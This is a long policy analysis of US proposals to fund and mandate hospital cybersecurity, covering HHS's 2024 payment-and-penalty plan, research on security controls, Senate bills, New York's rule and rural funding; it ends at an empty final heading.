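Security practices should cost a hospital much less than a new records system, so the smaller payment is more generous than it looks. For the small hospital in the earlier example, $400,000 covered about a third of the cost over five years, while HITECH payments covered up to half the cost of a records system for an average-sized hospital. HHS made up for the weaker subsidy with a larger penalty, except for critical access hospitals, whose penalty stayed at 1 percent.

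The legal basis matters more. By the time hospitals had to decide whether to buy records systems, Congress had already approved both the money and the penalties, and reversing either would have required another act of Congress. Hospitals in 2024 had only HHS's assurance that the money would come. A hospital that got the mandate without the subsidy would not have been in the same position as hospitals after 2009.

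Security may not be similar enough to electronic records for the same approach to work. Adler-Milstein and Jha suspected that the payments had worked because of a "sense of inevitability". Most hospitals planned to adopt electronic records someday, and the money made the purchase a higher priority. Electronic records can also help a hospital document and bill for care. A second login check brings in no revenue, and a hospital may not notice when it prevents a break-in.

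A records system is also hard to give up once a hospital has it. Staff use it for every patient and would notice within minutes if it stopped, so managers keep paying to run it after the subsidy ends. Security is easier to neglect, because ward staff won't notice a lapsed monitoring contract or a server left unpatched for months until someone breaks in.

Hospital defenses also weaken if left unchanged, because criminals look for new flaws and change their methods. A hospital that entered its medication orders electronically in 2013 could do so just as well in 2016 without changing anything, but three years without updating its defenses would have made it easier to attack. A security mandate therefore needs requirements that the government can update quickly. The records program is a poor model for this because its later stages were delayed by years. HHS has also been slow to update its security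 goals.

Finally, partial compliance with the electronic records requirements was still useful. A hospital that entered 30 percent of its medication orders electronically got much of the benefit for those patients, and CMS could set the threshold there and raise it later. In cybersecurity, however, attackers look for the accounts and machines that an organization has missed, like the one server at Change Healthcare that lacked a second login check.

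## Would the required practices have made hospitals harder to attack?

The required practices would probably have made hospitals harder to attack if hospitals had applied them to nearly every account and machine. Most hospitals already used the basic practices in some places when HHS made its plan, so the plan would have helped by closing the remaining gaps. Self-reporting is a poor way to find those gaps, but HHS has rarely used any other.

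### A second login check

Studies of multifactor authentication seem to conflict. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed research on which security controls work. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, which sells insurance against cyberattacks. In May 2024 Woods described the findings to American insurance regulators, according to minutes from their association (NAIC, 2024). One study had found that multifactor authentication reduced break-ins to individual accounts by 99 percent. Another compared it with ten other controls and linked it to the smallest reduction in insurance claims.

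For the second study, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched its customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims, Computer Weekly reported. Multifactor authentication helped only organizations that used it for all remote logins, all administrator accounts and all critical or sensitive data. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking research from Marsh McLennan reveals direct link between key cybersecurity controls*, those organizations were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, which works out to a reduction of about 29 percent.

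Both results can be right, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a hospital has 500 accounts reachable from the internet, and criminals have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into each one in a given year. They then have about a 39 percent chance of getting into at least one. If a second login check stops 99 percent of break-ins and covers every account, the hospital's risk falls to about 0.5 percent. If the check misses 50 accounts, the risk is about 5 percent, ten times as high. The real risk would be higher, because criminals would look for the unprotected accounts.

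Attackers can also use methods that don't involve a password, or trick staff into approving a false login. The Marsh McLennan figure also has weaknesses. Some customers may have answered the questionnaire wrongly, and those that adopted the strongest controls may have been the most likely targets.

### Patching and email

The evidence for fixing known flaws is strongest for fixing them quickly. Woods told the regulators that an organization's revenue and industry mattered most to its risk, but that patching speed seemed to be the most important technical control. In the Marsh McLennan study, fixing serious flaws within seven days tied for fourth among the controls. HHS's essential goal sets no deadline, so a hospital that took three months might have met it.

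*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined whether the British government's short list of basic controls would have stopped 45 past incidents. Patching would have helped in 19 of them, or 42 percent. An earlier study of a larger set of attacks had put the share at 87.5 percent. Both figures are judgments made in hindsight, and the gap between them shows how much they depend on which attacks researchers choose. The newer study concluded that the basic controls together would have stopped most of the attacks early on, but that organizations also needed to log and monitor activity on their systems. HHS put most logging and monitoring practices on its enhanced list.

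There is better evidence of how many hospitals have email protection than of how much it helps. HHS's *Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative*, published in 2023, drew on two surveys with 377 and 59 respondents and on conversations with 20 hospitals. Over 99 percent of the surveyed hospitals had basic protection against spam and phishing, and about 90 percent sent their staff fake phishing messages as training. Phishing was still the main way attackers got into hospitals. The filters may stop most phishing messages, but requiring basic filters would have changed little because nearly all the surveyed hospitals already had them.

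The same analysis shows where hospitals had gaps:

| Practice | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication in at least some places | Over 90% |
| Multifactor authentication on email | 88% |
| Multifactor authentication on remote network connections | 84% |
| Scanning for known flaws at least every three months | 89% |
| A written plan for dealing with the flaws they find | 53% |
| Separating vendors' connections from the rest of the network | 52% |

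Scanning for security flaws is cheap, and many hospitals did it. Fixing the flaws was harder, because hospitals lacked staff and had trouble deciding what to fix first. Some flaws have no patch. Ninety-six percent of hospitals said they were running old software or operating systems with known flaws, including in medical devices. To remove those flaws, a hospital may have to replace an imaging machine that still works well.

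HHS warned that the results might overstate how well protected hospitals were, since hospitals volunteered for the surveys and reported on themselves. The small hospitals that HHS talked to separately often didn't know how well protected they were. HHS's plan would therefore have had more to fix at the high-need hospitals than these percentages show.

### Does requiring security produce it?

Information systems researchers Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson have studied this question in American health care. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) distinguished organizations that invested in security before a breach from those that invested in response to one. The sample covered 2,386 health care organizations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model, which estimates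 how the rate of breaches over time varies with an organization's characteristics.

Investing in security early was associated with fewer and smaller breaches, while investing after a breach made no detectable difference. Johnson explained to a wider audience in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that early investment was also more cost effective. The benefits were larger across a state than within a single organization, which suggests that one hospital's defenses help protect others.

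Early investment was less effective when a law pushed organizations to make it. In the version of the model that measures investment in money, each extra unit of early investment was associated with a breach rate about 4 percent lower where no such law applied, but less than 1 percent lower where one did. An organization that must satisfy a rule may buy what the rule lists instead of studying its own weaknesses.

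The same results also give some evidence that mandates work. A legal requirement was associated with a breach rate about 79 percent lower, although this advantage shrank as an organization invested more. An organization under a legal requirement could therefore have gained less from each dollar and still had fewer breaches. The law may not have caused the whole difference, because the organizations may have differed in other ways. The data also predate the rise of ransomware as the main threat to hospitals.

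*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, helps to explain the pattern. It found that compliance did not affect actual security at hospitals with well-developed security operations. But compliance did improve the protection of patient information at the worst hospitals, according to Kroll (2014), the security company whose surveys supplied the data. If that is right, HHS had reason to concentrate on hospitals with few defenses and to expect less from the rest.

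The closest test of HHS's approach is Kwon and Johnson's 2018 paper, *Meaningful Healthcare Security*. They asked whether hospitals had fewer breaches after attesting to the first stage of meaningful use, the standard that earned them federal payments for electronic records. Participants had to attest to the risk analysis that hospitals still attest to today, and also that they had installed security updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they found, according to *13. Protect Electronic Health Information*, a manual from the software vendor SOAPware.

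Kwon and Johnson paired hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. The results depended on the kind of breach:

| Kind of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

The first row matters most for ransomware. It fits a hospital that fixes some weaknesses to attest and then does little more, though a single lasting improvement would look much the same. The rise in accidents may have come from staff learning new records systems. Hospitals adopted these systems and attested to their security at about the same time, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. Still, it gives some support to the idea that a requirement backed by money can reduce break-ins, even when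 hospitals report on their own compliance.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, are more pessimistic. They studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013, and distinguished hospitals that build a practice into their daily work from those that adopt it mainly for show. Security spending reduced breaches over time only at hospitals that built the practices into their work. Smaller hospitals and those in smaller chains were more likely to adopt them mainly for show.

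The researchers could not observe which hospitals were adopting the practices only for show. They inferred it partly from how each hospital's breach risk changed over time, so the worse results in the group they labeled "symbolic" are unsurprising. Still, their account is plausible for a hospital that has only two IT workers and must fill in a form. The small hospitals that would gain most from real improvements may also be the most tempted to make them only on paper.

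Newer work adds little. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared 15 organizations before and after they adopted new sets of controls. All improved, but four financial firms improved least, by 4 to 9 percent, probably because binding rules had already given them better monitoring and stricter access controls, according to the study. That explanation supports mandates, but the study did not test it, and banks have more money than rural hospitals. Marsh's 2025 report again found that organizations had to deploy controls fully and configure them properly, according to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*.

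### Do penalties weaken the defenders?

Two days after HHS published its plan, the American Hospital Association wrote to the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee to oppose the penalties. It argued that no organization can be immune from attack, and that HHS was blaming victims and taking money from their defenses. In April, it added that the federal government should instead go after the attackers, using its intelligence and military powers as well as the courts.

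Senator Wyden said he had expected the opposition. According to SC Media, he called the private sector's resistance to effective rules "the number one reason" that critical infrastructure was so unprepared "for even unsophisticated cyberattacks". His reply to AHA did not address its point about money. HHS's answer to that point was to pay the neediest hospitals first.

HHS proposed penalizing hospitals that hadn't adopted the practices, whether or not they had been attacked. A hospital that had adopted them would not have been penalized even if it was attacked, so AHA's complaint about punishing victims doesn't fit the proposal. The complaint applies better to HIPAA enforcement, which often begins after a breach.

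The argument about money is stronger, but hospitals that fail lose money while others spend more to avoid failing, and the two effects have to be weighed against each other. In *Fool Me Twice?*, Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) examined which effect is larger among American firms in general. They followed 4,622 firms that had already been breached and compared state laws from 2005 to 2016. A firm had on average 0.054 fewer further breaches a year where state law let consumers sue over a breach.

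The researchers describe this as a reduction of up to 50 percent, based on their model's starting rate of 0.108 breaches a year. The firms in their data averaged only 0.036, so the percentage isn't reliable. The direction of the effect was the same in several versions of the model. Some of the reduction could come from firms hiding breaches, since those that fear a lawsuit have more reason to do so. Even so, these sanctions took money from firms that criminals had already attacked, and that loss did not lead to more reported breaches.

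HHS's 2023 analysis also suggests that money is only part of the problem. Among larger hospitals that reported mature defenses, security spending varied more than tenfold, from 0.07 to 0.75 percent of revenue. In the survey with 59 respondents, the number of recommended practices a hospital had in place was strongly related to clear ownership of the security program, but not strongly related to security spending as a share of revenue. Some hospitals could probably improve by putting someone in charge and using their existing money better.

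That is little help to a small hospital with no money to redirect, and a penalty would leave it with even less. HHS could have reduced this harm by holding the penalty and returning it once the hospital fixed the problem. AHA's argument is weak for hospitals with healthier finances, and the records program suggests most of them would have complied before they lost any money.

### What HHS has checked so far

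HHS's record gives little reason to assume, as both sides did, that it would enforce its requirements. The 2009 law that paid hospitals for electronic records also required HHS to audit compliance with HIPAA periodically. HHS's Office for Civil Rights audited 166 health organizations and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017, and had done no more audits by late 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume* (2024). HHS later counted about 1.8 million regulated establishments and companies, so the audits covered roughly one in 8,700.

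*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, a November 2024 report by the HHS inspector general, found that those audits had assessed only 8 of 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules. Two of the eight concerned administrative safeguards under the Security Rule, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards. The inspector general concluded that the Office for Civil Rights' oversight of the audits had not been effective at improving security.

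The office had a lot of other work, including the 64,592 breach reports it received in 2022, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OIG* (2024). Nearly all of those breaches must have been small, since only 712 large ones were reported that year. Holland & Knight (2024) noted that the office cited "financial and staffing limitations" in its response to the inspector general.

HHS has since begun a new round of audits for 2024 and 2025, covering selected parts of the Security Rule, and promised to publish the overall findings. By July 2026 the office had carried out three of the inspector general's four recommendations, including one to extend the audits to physical and technical safeguards. The fourth called for written standards to make sure that organizations promptly correct the problems auditors find. The office had not carried it out when the inspector general closed it.

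Hospitals have had a legal duty to protect electronic records for two decades, but HHS has seldom checked whether they do, and few organizations have faced even an audit. This weakens AHA's claim that enforcement would drain hospitals' resources. It also casts some doubt on Wyden's view that industry opposition to rules is the main problem.

### Attestations, audits and recovery tests

HHS could have avoided hiring auditors by asking hospitals to attest that they had adopted the practices, as they do for electronic records. But an attestation mostly shows what a manager believes. Woods told the insurance regulators that a yes-or-no answer doesn't provide enough information, and gave Change Healthcare's inconsistent use of multifactor authentication as an example.

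Fear of prosecution makes hospitals less likely to lie outright. The lawyer Marshall (2014) warned hospitals' lawyers in *Attestations and Potential Liability Under Meaningful Use* that a hospital may be liable under the False Claims Act if it falsely attests to get federal money. That law does little about honest oversights, and a cautious manager has some reason not to look for problems.

An independent auditor can examine the systems directly, but what the auditor finds depends on how many the auditor tests. If a hospital has 40 ways to log in from outside and two of them lack a second identity check, an auditor who tests five at random has a 24 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Testing 20 raises the chance to 76 percent. If the hospital has left an old server off its inventory, an auditor who works from that inventory won't find it, however large the sample is.

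Audits may still change what hospitals do, because managers prepare for them. Angst and colleagues cite a 2006 study of quality management programs, which are efforts to improve how a hospital runs. It found that American hospitals facing active inspections and enforcement were more likely to put these programs into real use. HHS would have needed hospitals to respond the same way on security, though they might not have.

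In a recovery test, staff shut down a copy of an important system, or treat the real one as lost, then try to rebuild it from backups while doctors and nurses work without it. The hospital learns whether its backups work and how many days it would take to reopen, though not how well it can keep attackers out. Recovering quickly may matter more to patients than having a second login check on every account, because the harm grows with the length of the outage.

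| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | What managers believe is in place | Forgotten systems, partial coverage and false answers |
| Independent audit | Whether the practices work on the systems the auditor examines | Systems outside the sample and later changes |
| Recovery test | How long the hospital needs to restore its systems | Data theft and weaknesses that let attackers in |

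Recovery tests take staff time, and a careless one could disrupt patient care. They also don't prevent data theft, so a regulator would want audits as well. Wyden and Warner later included both in their bill.

When HHS surveyed hospitals, only about a fifth held quarterly exercises in which staff talk through a simulated attack, and fewer held exercises in which one team attacks the hospital's systems and another defends them. Hospitals also reported covering only 30 percent of what HHS's analysis looked for in planning and testing recovery with their suppliers.

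HHS's plan would have been slow to change this. Its essential goals include having a recovery plan, but rehearsing that plan is only an enhanced goal, so a hospital could have avoided the 2029 penalty without ever rehearsing its plan.

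## Which other combinations of money and mandate have been proposed or tried for hospitals?

Congress left the hospital money in HHS's 2024 plan out of the budget it adopted, and the Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2026 had no dedicated cybersecurity money for hospitals either, according to Progressive Charlestown (2026), a Rhode Island news site. That request covered cybersecurity only through broader funding for agencies such as CISA.

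HHS had planned to make its first payments in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A hospital that decided in March 2024 to wait for this money before improving its defenses has waited more than two and a half years without receiving any.

Hospitals have not faced the new penalties either. In 2024, CHIME's *Cheat sheet cybersecurity incentives and penalties under consideration* told hospital technology executives to expect an announcement of hospital-specific mandates before the end of the year. Two years later, no such federal mandate is in force. But senators, regulators and states have tried other ways to combine money with requirements, and one bill has passed the Senate.

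### Payments and penalties in one law

In September 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have written HHS's plan into law and expanded it considerably. Andrea Palm, then HHS deputy secretary, welcomed it and called mandatory requirements "essential" for all organizations that hold sensitive data, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2024).

The Senate Finance Committee's bill, the *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), kept HHS's two sums and payment years. The money would have come directly from Medicare's trust fund, so Congress would not have had to approve it each year.

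The senators also defined "high-need" hospitals, which HHS had not done. Every critical access hospital could have applied for a share of the $800 million, as could most other rural hospitals, hospitals in Puerto Rico, and hospitals run by the Indian Health Service or a tribe. A city hospital could have qualified if enough of its Medicare patients had low incomes.

The test for city hospitals is badly drafted. Its literal wording would require at least 75 percent of a hospital's Medicare patients to be poor enough to qualify for Medicaid or for help with drug costs, and few hospitals would pass. The senators probably meant to cover the quarter of hospitals with the highest shares of such patients.

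The Senate Finance Committee's *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act*, a section-by-section summary, puts the number of hospitals receiving the first payments at 2,000. That looks low, because critical access hospitals alone number 1,378, leaving only about 620 places for all other categories. If more hospitals had qualified and asked for money, the average payment would have fallen below $400,000.

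HHS would have paid each hospital "a proportional share" and chosen the basis for calculating it. The section on payments would not have required a hospital to return the money if it never adopted the practices.

The Medicare penalties rose in steps and were far smaller than the maximums in HHS's plan. The table shows both sets of penalties for a hospital with $10 million a year in Medicare base payments, using the 2027 market basket increase for HHS's plan.

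| Fiscal year | Cut to the market basket increase | Cut to the base payment | Yearly loss under the bill | Maximum loss under HHS's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.25 points | None | $25,000 | $320,000 |
| 2030 | 0.5 points | 0.25% | $75,000 | $320,000 |
| 2031 | 0.75 points | 0.5% | $125,000 | $420,000 |
| 2032 | 1 point | 0.75% | $175,000 | $420,000 |
| 2033 onward | 1 point | 1% | $200,000 | $420,000 |

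With the subsidy, the security practices in the earlier example cost such a hospital $850,000 over five years and saved it about $100,000 in losses from attacks. HHS's maximum penalties would have added $1.06 million to the cost of not adopting the practices, enough to make adoption worthwhile. The bill's Medicare penalties would have added only $225,000 over the same years, so a hospital that cared only about its finances would have accepted the penalties rather than adopt the practices.

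An average critical access hospital would have lost about $135,000 from 2029 through 2031, half as much as under HHS's plan. CMS could also have excused any hospital for hardship, normally for no more than five years.

From 2031, a hospital would have needed to adopt the enhanced practices to avoid the Medicare penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which reserved the enhanced requirements for organizations important to national security or to the health system as a whole. A 25-bed hospital could have met every security requirement that applied to it and still lost Medicare money for not meeting standards HHS had designed for companies like Change Healthcare.

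### Audits, signatures and fines

The bill's security requirements would have covered many more organizations than its payments. HHS would have had to write minimum requirements for every organization that HIPAA covers, including business associates, and review them at least every two years. Stricter requirements would have applied to companies whose failure would have "a debilitating impact" on access to care or the stability of the health system. Those companies would almost certainly have included Change Healthcare.

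Each organization would also have had to do several things every year:

- Analyze its security risks, including those that come from its business associates.
- Write a plan for recovering from an attack or another failure of its systems.
- Run a stress test, a realistic simulation of whether it could keep treating patients and rebuild its systems in time.
- Hire an independent auditor to check its compliance.
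- Publish a statement of compliance signed by its chief executive and its head of security.

These duties would have addressed the main weakness of attestation: nobody has to look for the forgotten server. Under the bill, anyone who knowingly submitted false information could have gone to prison for up to ten years. An executive who didn't know about an old server would have committed no crime, but having to sign the statement would have been a good reason to ask. The hospital penalties would still have depended on attestation, although CMS could have compared it with the yearly audits.

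HHS could have waived the audits and stress tests for an organization if, taking its revenue into account, the burden significantly outweighed the benefits. Waivers would have spared small hospitals a large expense, but they would also have left HHS with the least information about the hospitals with the weakest defenses.

Each year, HHS itself would have had to audit at least 20 of about 1.8 million organizations, or one in 90,000. But it would have had to consider an organization's importance to the health system, past violations and any complaints, so a company like Change would have been much more likely to be audited than a rural clinic.

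The bill would have removed the caps on HIPAA security fines and set new minimums of $500 for an organization that did not know of a violation and $250,000 for one that willfully neglected the rules and failed to correct the problem. A hospital that accepted the Medicare penalty instead of doing the work would presumably have faced the higher minimum. In the example, three such fines over five years would have made adoption the cheaper choice, but two would not quite have been enough.

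The fines therefore mattered more than the Medicare cuts, and their effect would have depended on whether HHS's Office for Civil Rights imposed them. The office would have kept the money it collected, except for a share that HHS could set aside for people harmed by the violations.

HHS could have paid for enforcement by charging every covered organization a fee proportional to its revenue, up to a total of $50 million in fiscal year 2027. If national health spending is about $5 trillion, an average hospital with $228 million in revenue would have paid about $2,300 that year, and UnitedHealth, with $370 billion, about $3.7 million. CMS would have received a separate $115 million to run the hospital program.

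In another Senate Finance Committee document making the case for the *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act*, the bill's sponsors called attacks on health care "entirely preventable" and blamed lax security. That overstates what these controls can do, even at a hospital that applies them everywhere.

The timing would also have been awkward for poor hospitals, because the subsidy and the mandate would have arrived at nearly the same time. If the bill had become law at the end of 2024, independent audits would have started in mid-2025, over a year before HHS's first payment. The minimum requirements would have taken effect at the end of 2026, within three months of that payment. Only the Medicare penalties would have started much later, in October 2028.

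Congress did not pass the bill, and the senators reintroduced it on September 17, 2026. It still offers $1.3 billion, including $800 million for rural hospitals and those in underserved urban communities, and requires minimum standards, yearly tests and independent audits, according to *Warner, Wyden Introduce Bill to Strengthen Health Care Cybersecurity* (Gatz, 2026). The sums have not grown since March 2024, although hospitals' costs have. The dates in the 2024 text are no longer workable, because its first payment year began two weeks after the senators reintroduced the bill.

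Both sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans control the Senate. *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance* (Muoio, 2026) presented the money as the counterpart to tighter enforcement. That combination has been before Congress for two years, and neither chamber has voted on it.

### A mandate with grants that Congress has yet to fund

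Warner had more success with a milder bill. On September 30, 2026, the Senate passed the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. Warner wrote it with fellow Democrat Maggie Hassan and Republicans Bill Cassidy and John Cornyn, according to Gatz (2026), in *Senate Unanimously Passes Warner Bill to Harden Health Care Against Cyberattacks*.

A replacement text that Cassidy submitted in June, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would make HHS rewrite the HIPAA Security Rule to require multifactor authentication, encryption of health information, and monitoring that includes simulated attacks. HHS would base the other requirements on national frameworks and the cybersecurity performance goals. The new rules would cover business associates as well as hospitals and take effect 36 months after the bill became law.

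The June text has no Medicare penalty. HHS would enforce the requirements as it enforces HIPAA now, by investigating organizations and fining them. It could be lenient with those in "extraordinary circumstances".

Cassidy's bill also rewards organizations for good security. A 2021 law requires HHS to consider whether an organization already had recognized security practices when setting a fine or the length of an audit. The bill would give HHS a year to write regulations explaining how it will do this. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform* describes the result as a formal safe harbor that could reduce penalties. Wyden and Warner's 2024 bill would have repealed the same provision. Warner backed both bills, although they rest on opposite theories of what makes a hospital act.

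The grants are less certain than the mandate. Nonprofit hospitals, rural health clinics, federally funded health centers and Indian Health Service facilities could apply for up to three years of support to hire security staff, replace old data systems, pay outside firms or prepare for attacks. Each applicant would need a plan for continuing the work after the grant ended, which is sensible because staff costs would have exhausted HHS's one-time payments.

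For-profit hospitals could not apply. Many small rural hospitals belong to counties or local hospital districts, and the June text does not make clear whether those hospitals count as nonprofit. HHS "may" consider an applicant's need but would not have to, so a large hospital with a good grant writer might have a better chance of a grant than a small one with two IT workers.

The grants also have no funding yet. Congress normally funds such programs in two steps, first authorizing a program and then appropriating money for it in a separate law. The Senate HELP Committee's February version of the bill, the *Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act of 2026* (2026), authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for fiscal years 2026 through 2030, but HHS would still have needed an appropriation before it could spend anything. Cassidy's June text kept the grant program but dropped that authorization,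 possibly because a single senator worried about spending can block a bill that needs unanimous consent.

Congress could still fund the grants later, since HHS would have the power to award them. If Congress funded them quickly, hospitals would get up to three years of help before the requirements took effect, much the same sequence as in HHS's plan. If Congress never funded them, the requirements would still take effect, because the June text doesn't make them conditional on the money.

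In March 2026, *Health care is getting a cybersecurity upgrade other sectors should too*, from the technology policy institute ITIF, called the bill "a strong blueprint" for other industries because it combined standards with targeted grants. But the grant program has no appropriation, so the bill does not yet do much to combine the two.

HHS would have to give rural hospitals guidance within a year, followed by technical assistance. Suggested measures include sharing IT management with neighboring hospitals and hiring a part-time security chief from an outside firm. These could help a small budget go further, but hospitals would still have to find the money.

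The bill has not become law. A Senate committee approved it 22 to 1 in February, according to Hooper Lundy's *Senate Committee Passes Cybersecurity Bill*. In October, Greig (2026) noted in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare* that House leaders of both parties did not respond when a reporter asked about it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Health Hearing* page lists a hearing on proposals to strengthen health care cybersecurity, but the House does not appear to have voted on this bill by early December. If the House doesn't vote on it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

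Even if the president signed it in December 2026, hospitals would not have to meet the requirements until December 2029. HHS's original plan would have begun cutting payments 14 months earlier.

### Why the hospital association came around

In 2024 the American Hospital Association (AHA) vowed to oppose mandates, fines and Medicare cuts, Bloomberg Law reported. In 2026 it backed a bill that contains a mandate and relies on fines.

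According to Greig, AHA praised the bill for including grants to help hospitals adopt security measures. AHA had already asked for such help in December 2022, before HHS had proposed any of this. In its response to Warner's policy ideas, *AHA Letter to Senator Warner on Cybersecurity Policy Options* (2022), it recommended grants and financial incentives for adopting good practices, as Industrial Cyber's *AHA responds to Senator Warner on cybersecurity policy options in healthcare sector* recounts.

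In the same letter, AHA asked the government to keep privacy and security rules together under HIPAA instead of adding a second framework. The Senate bill does this, while HHS's plan put the security requirements into a Medicare payment program.

AHA's other main complaint in 2024 was that HHS was penalizing hospitals for a problem that came mostly from their suppliers. The Senate bill would also bind business associates. AHA still wants to know whether the rules would cover other outside companies, and argues that any third party handling health information should meet the same standards. AHA can point to recent breaches at such companies. In September 2026 the health data company Aesto told regulators that a cyberattack had exposed the information of more than 9.5 million people, and a March attack on CareCloud, which sells electronic records, affected 3.7 million.

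AHA has therefore changed its position on mandates but has not had to change it on Medicare cuts. Those cuts would have applied to every hospital that failed to meet the requirements, while the Office for Civil Rights acts against very few organizations and, under the Senate bill, would have to consider leniency for those with recognized practices. A hospital lobbyist could reasonably prefer a strict rule with rare fines to a looser one with a penalty every October.

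Garcia, who represented the health sector's coordinating council at a Senate hearing in July 2025, similarly asked Congress for a "cyber safety net" for providers in underserved areas, built on "accountability and incentives". He also wanted stricter standards for technology suppliers. Hospitals seem willing to accept requirements if someone else helps pay and their vendors have to follow the same rules, but nobody knows yet whether they would accept Medicare penalties on those terms.

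### A mandate without money

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, HHS published a proposed rewrite of the HIPAA Security Rule. It would impose new requirements without needing a new law, and it offers hospitals no money.

The proposal is much more specific than the performance goals. HHS would abolish the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures, so a hospital could no longer leave out encryption by documenting a reason. Multifactor authentication and encryption would become mandatory, with limited exceptions. A hospital would have to fix critical flaws within 15 days where a patch was available, test its defenses with a simulated attack every year, and have procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. It would also need written verification every year that each business associate had the required technical safeguards.

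These deadlines improve on the essential goals, which have none. The vendor check is useful too, because it gives a small hospital a legal reason to demand information that a large supplier might otherwise refuse, but it does not give the hospital a way to verify the answer.

If the rule cost about as much as the program in the earlier example, the small hospital in that example would have to pay the whole $1.25 million over five years itself, without a subsidy. HHS proposed to give organizations roughly eight months to comply after publishing the final rule. If a hospital doesn't have the money and cannot borrow it, a short deadline and the threat of a fine will not help it pay.

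HHS does not expect to finish the rule before July 2027. Under the proposed timetable, hospitals would then have to comply by about March 2028. The current administration could still soften the rule or drop it. If Congress passed the Senate bill, HHS would have to write some version of these requirements, but hospitals would probably have until at least the end of 2029 to meet them.

### New York pays and regulates at the same time

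New York is the clearest case of a government that has both funded and required hospital cybersecurity. When its hospital cybersecurity rule was still a draft, a commentator in SC Media's *When it comes to solving the ongoing cybersecurity crisis in healthcare* predicted that states would have to lead because Congress could not agree on anything. New York finished the rule in October 2024. From then on, hospitals had to report serious attacks to the state within 72 hours. They had until October 2025 to meet the other requirements, such as appointing a security chief and using multifactor authentication for access from outside their networks.

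New York made $650 million available for health care technology, part of it meant for security. That is half of what HHS wanted for hospitals in the whole country. A hospital has to win a grant to get any of the money, but it must follow the state's rule by a set deadline whether it wins one or not. HHS, by contrast, had intended to promise every poor hospital a payment first.

A state can do this more easily than HHS could. New York's health department licenses the hospitals it regulates, so it does not need a Medicare formula to put pressure on them. But its rule covers only hospitals, so it cannot require a clearinghouse in another state to protect its servers.

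Rhode Island has a cybersecurity strategy but lacks strong, enforceable requirements for hospitals, according to Progressive Charlestown. Researchers could compare attacks and recovery times at New York's hospitals with those at hospitals in states without such a rule. They would have trouble separating the effects of the rule and the money, as they did with electronic records. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence than any of the estimates HHS and its critics have relied on.

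### Money without requirements

The largest new source of federal money for rural hospitals is the Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress created in July 2025. It gives states $50 billion over five years, which they may spend on better cybersecurity, among other purposes. CMS approved awards for all 50 states in December 2025.

States could match the $800 million that HHS had wanted for high-need hospitals by spending 1.6 percent of the money on hospital security, but they are not required to. Security has to compete with recruiting nurses, treating addiction, keeping maternity wards open and other rural hospital needs, and a governor will find it easier to announce a new clinic than a prevented cyberattack.

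The program's advantage over HHS's plan is that the money exists. It comes in yearly installments, so a state could pay for several years of security staff or for a monitoring service that its small hospitals share. But the funding ends after 2030, and no hospital faces a penalty for letting its defenses lapse afterward.

The American Hospital Association has also supported this kind of help, endorsing a bill on the rural cybersecurity workforce in January 2026 (*AHA Support for Senate Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Enhancement Act*, 2026). More trained workers would help, though rural hospitals would still have to compete for them with employers that can pay more.

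Aid without a mandate helps hospitals that want better security but cannot afford it. It does not get hospitals to pay for security when they have the money but prefer to spend it on something else.

### Loans only for hospitals that meet the standards

Warner had proposed a different approach in March 2024, eleven days after HHS published its plan. Under his Health Care Cybersecurity Improvement Act, a hospital hit by a future cyberattack could have received advance Medicare payments, like those CMS made after the Change outage, only if it met minimum security standards. If the attack was on one of its suppliers, the supplier would also have had to meet them. The condition would have taken effect two years after the bill became law.

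The idea costs the government almost nothing and pressures suppliers through their customers. But the incentive is weak in ordinary times. For a hospital with $10 million a year in Medicare base payments, a 30-day advance would be about $820,000. Borrowing that much elsewhere for 90 days at 8 percent interest would cost about $16,000. A hospital would not spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on security to avoid a small chance of paying that interest.

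A hospital that no bank would lend to could miss its payroll if it lost the advance, so the threat is strongest against the hospitals least able to pay for better defenses. They would also suffer for a supplier's failure that they had no way to detect. AHA complained about the same unfairness in HHS's plan.

The threat to withhold advance payments is also hard to believe. If another clearinghouse like Change Healthcare went down because it had failed to meet the standards, and hundreds of hospitals could not pay their nurses, CMS would come under enormous pressure to lend to them anyway, and hospitals know it. Wyden and Warner's later bill would have confirmed HHS's power to make advance payments after a cyberattack, and the Senate Finance Committee summary lists no security condition for them.

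### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

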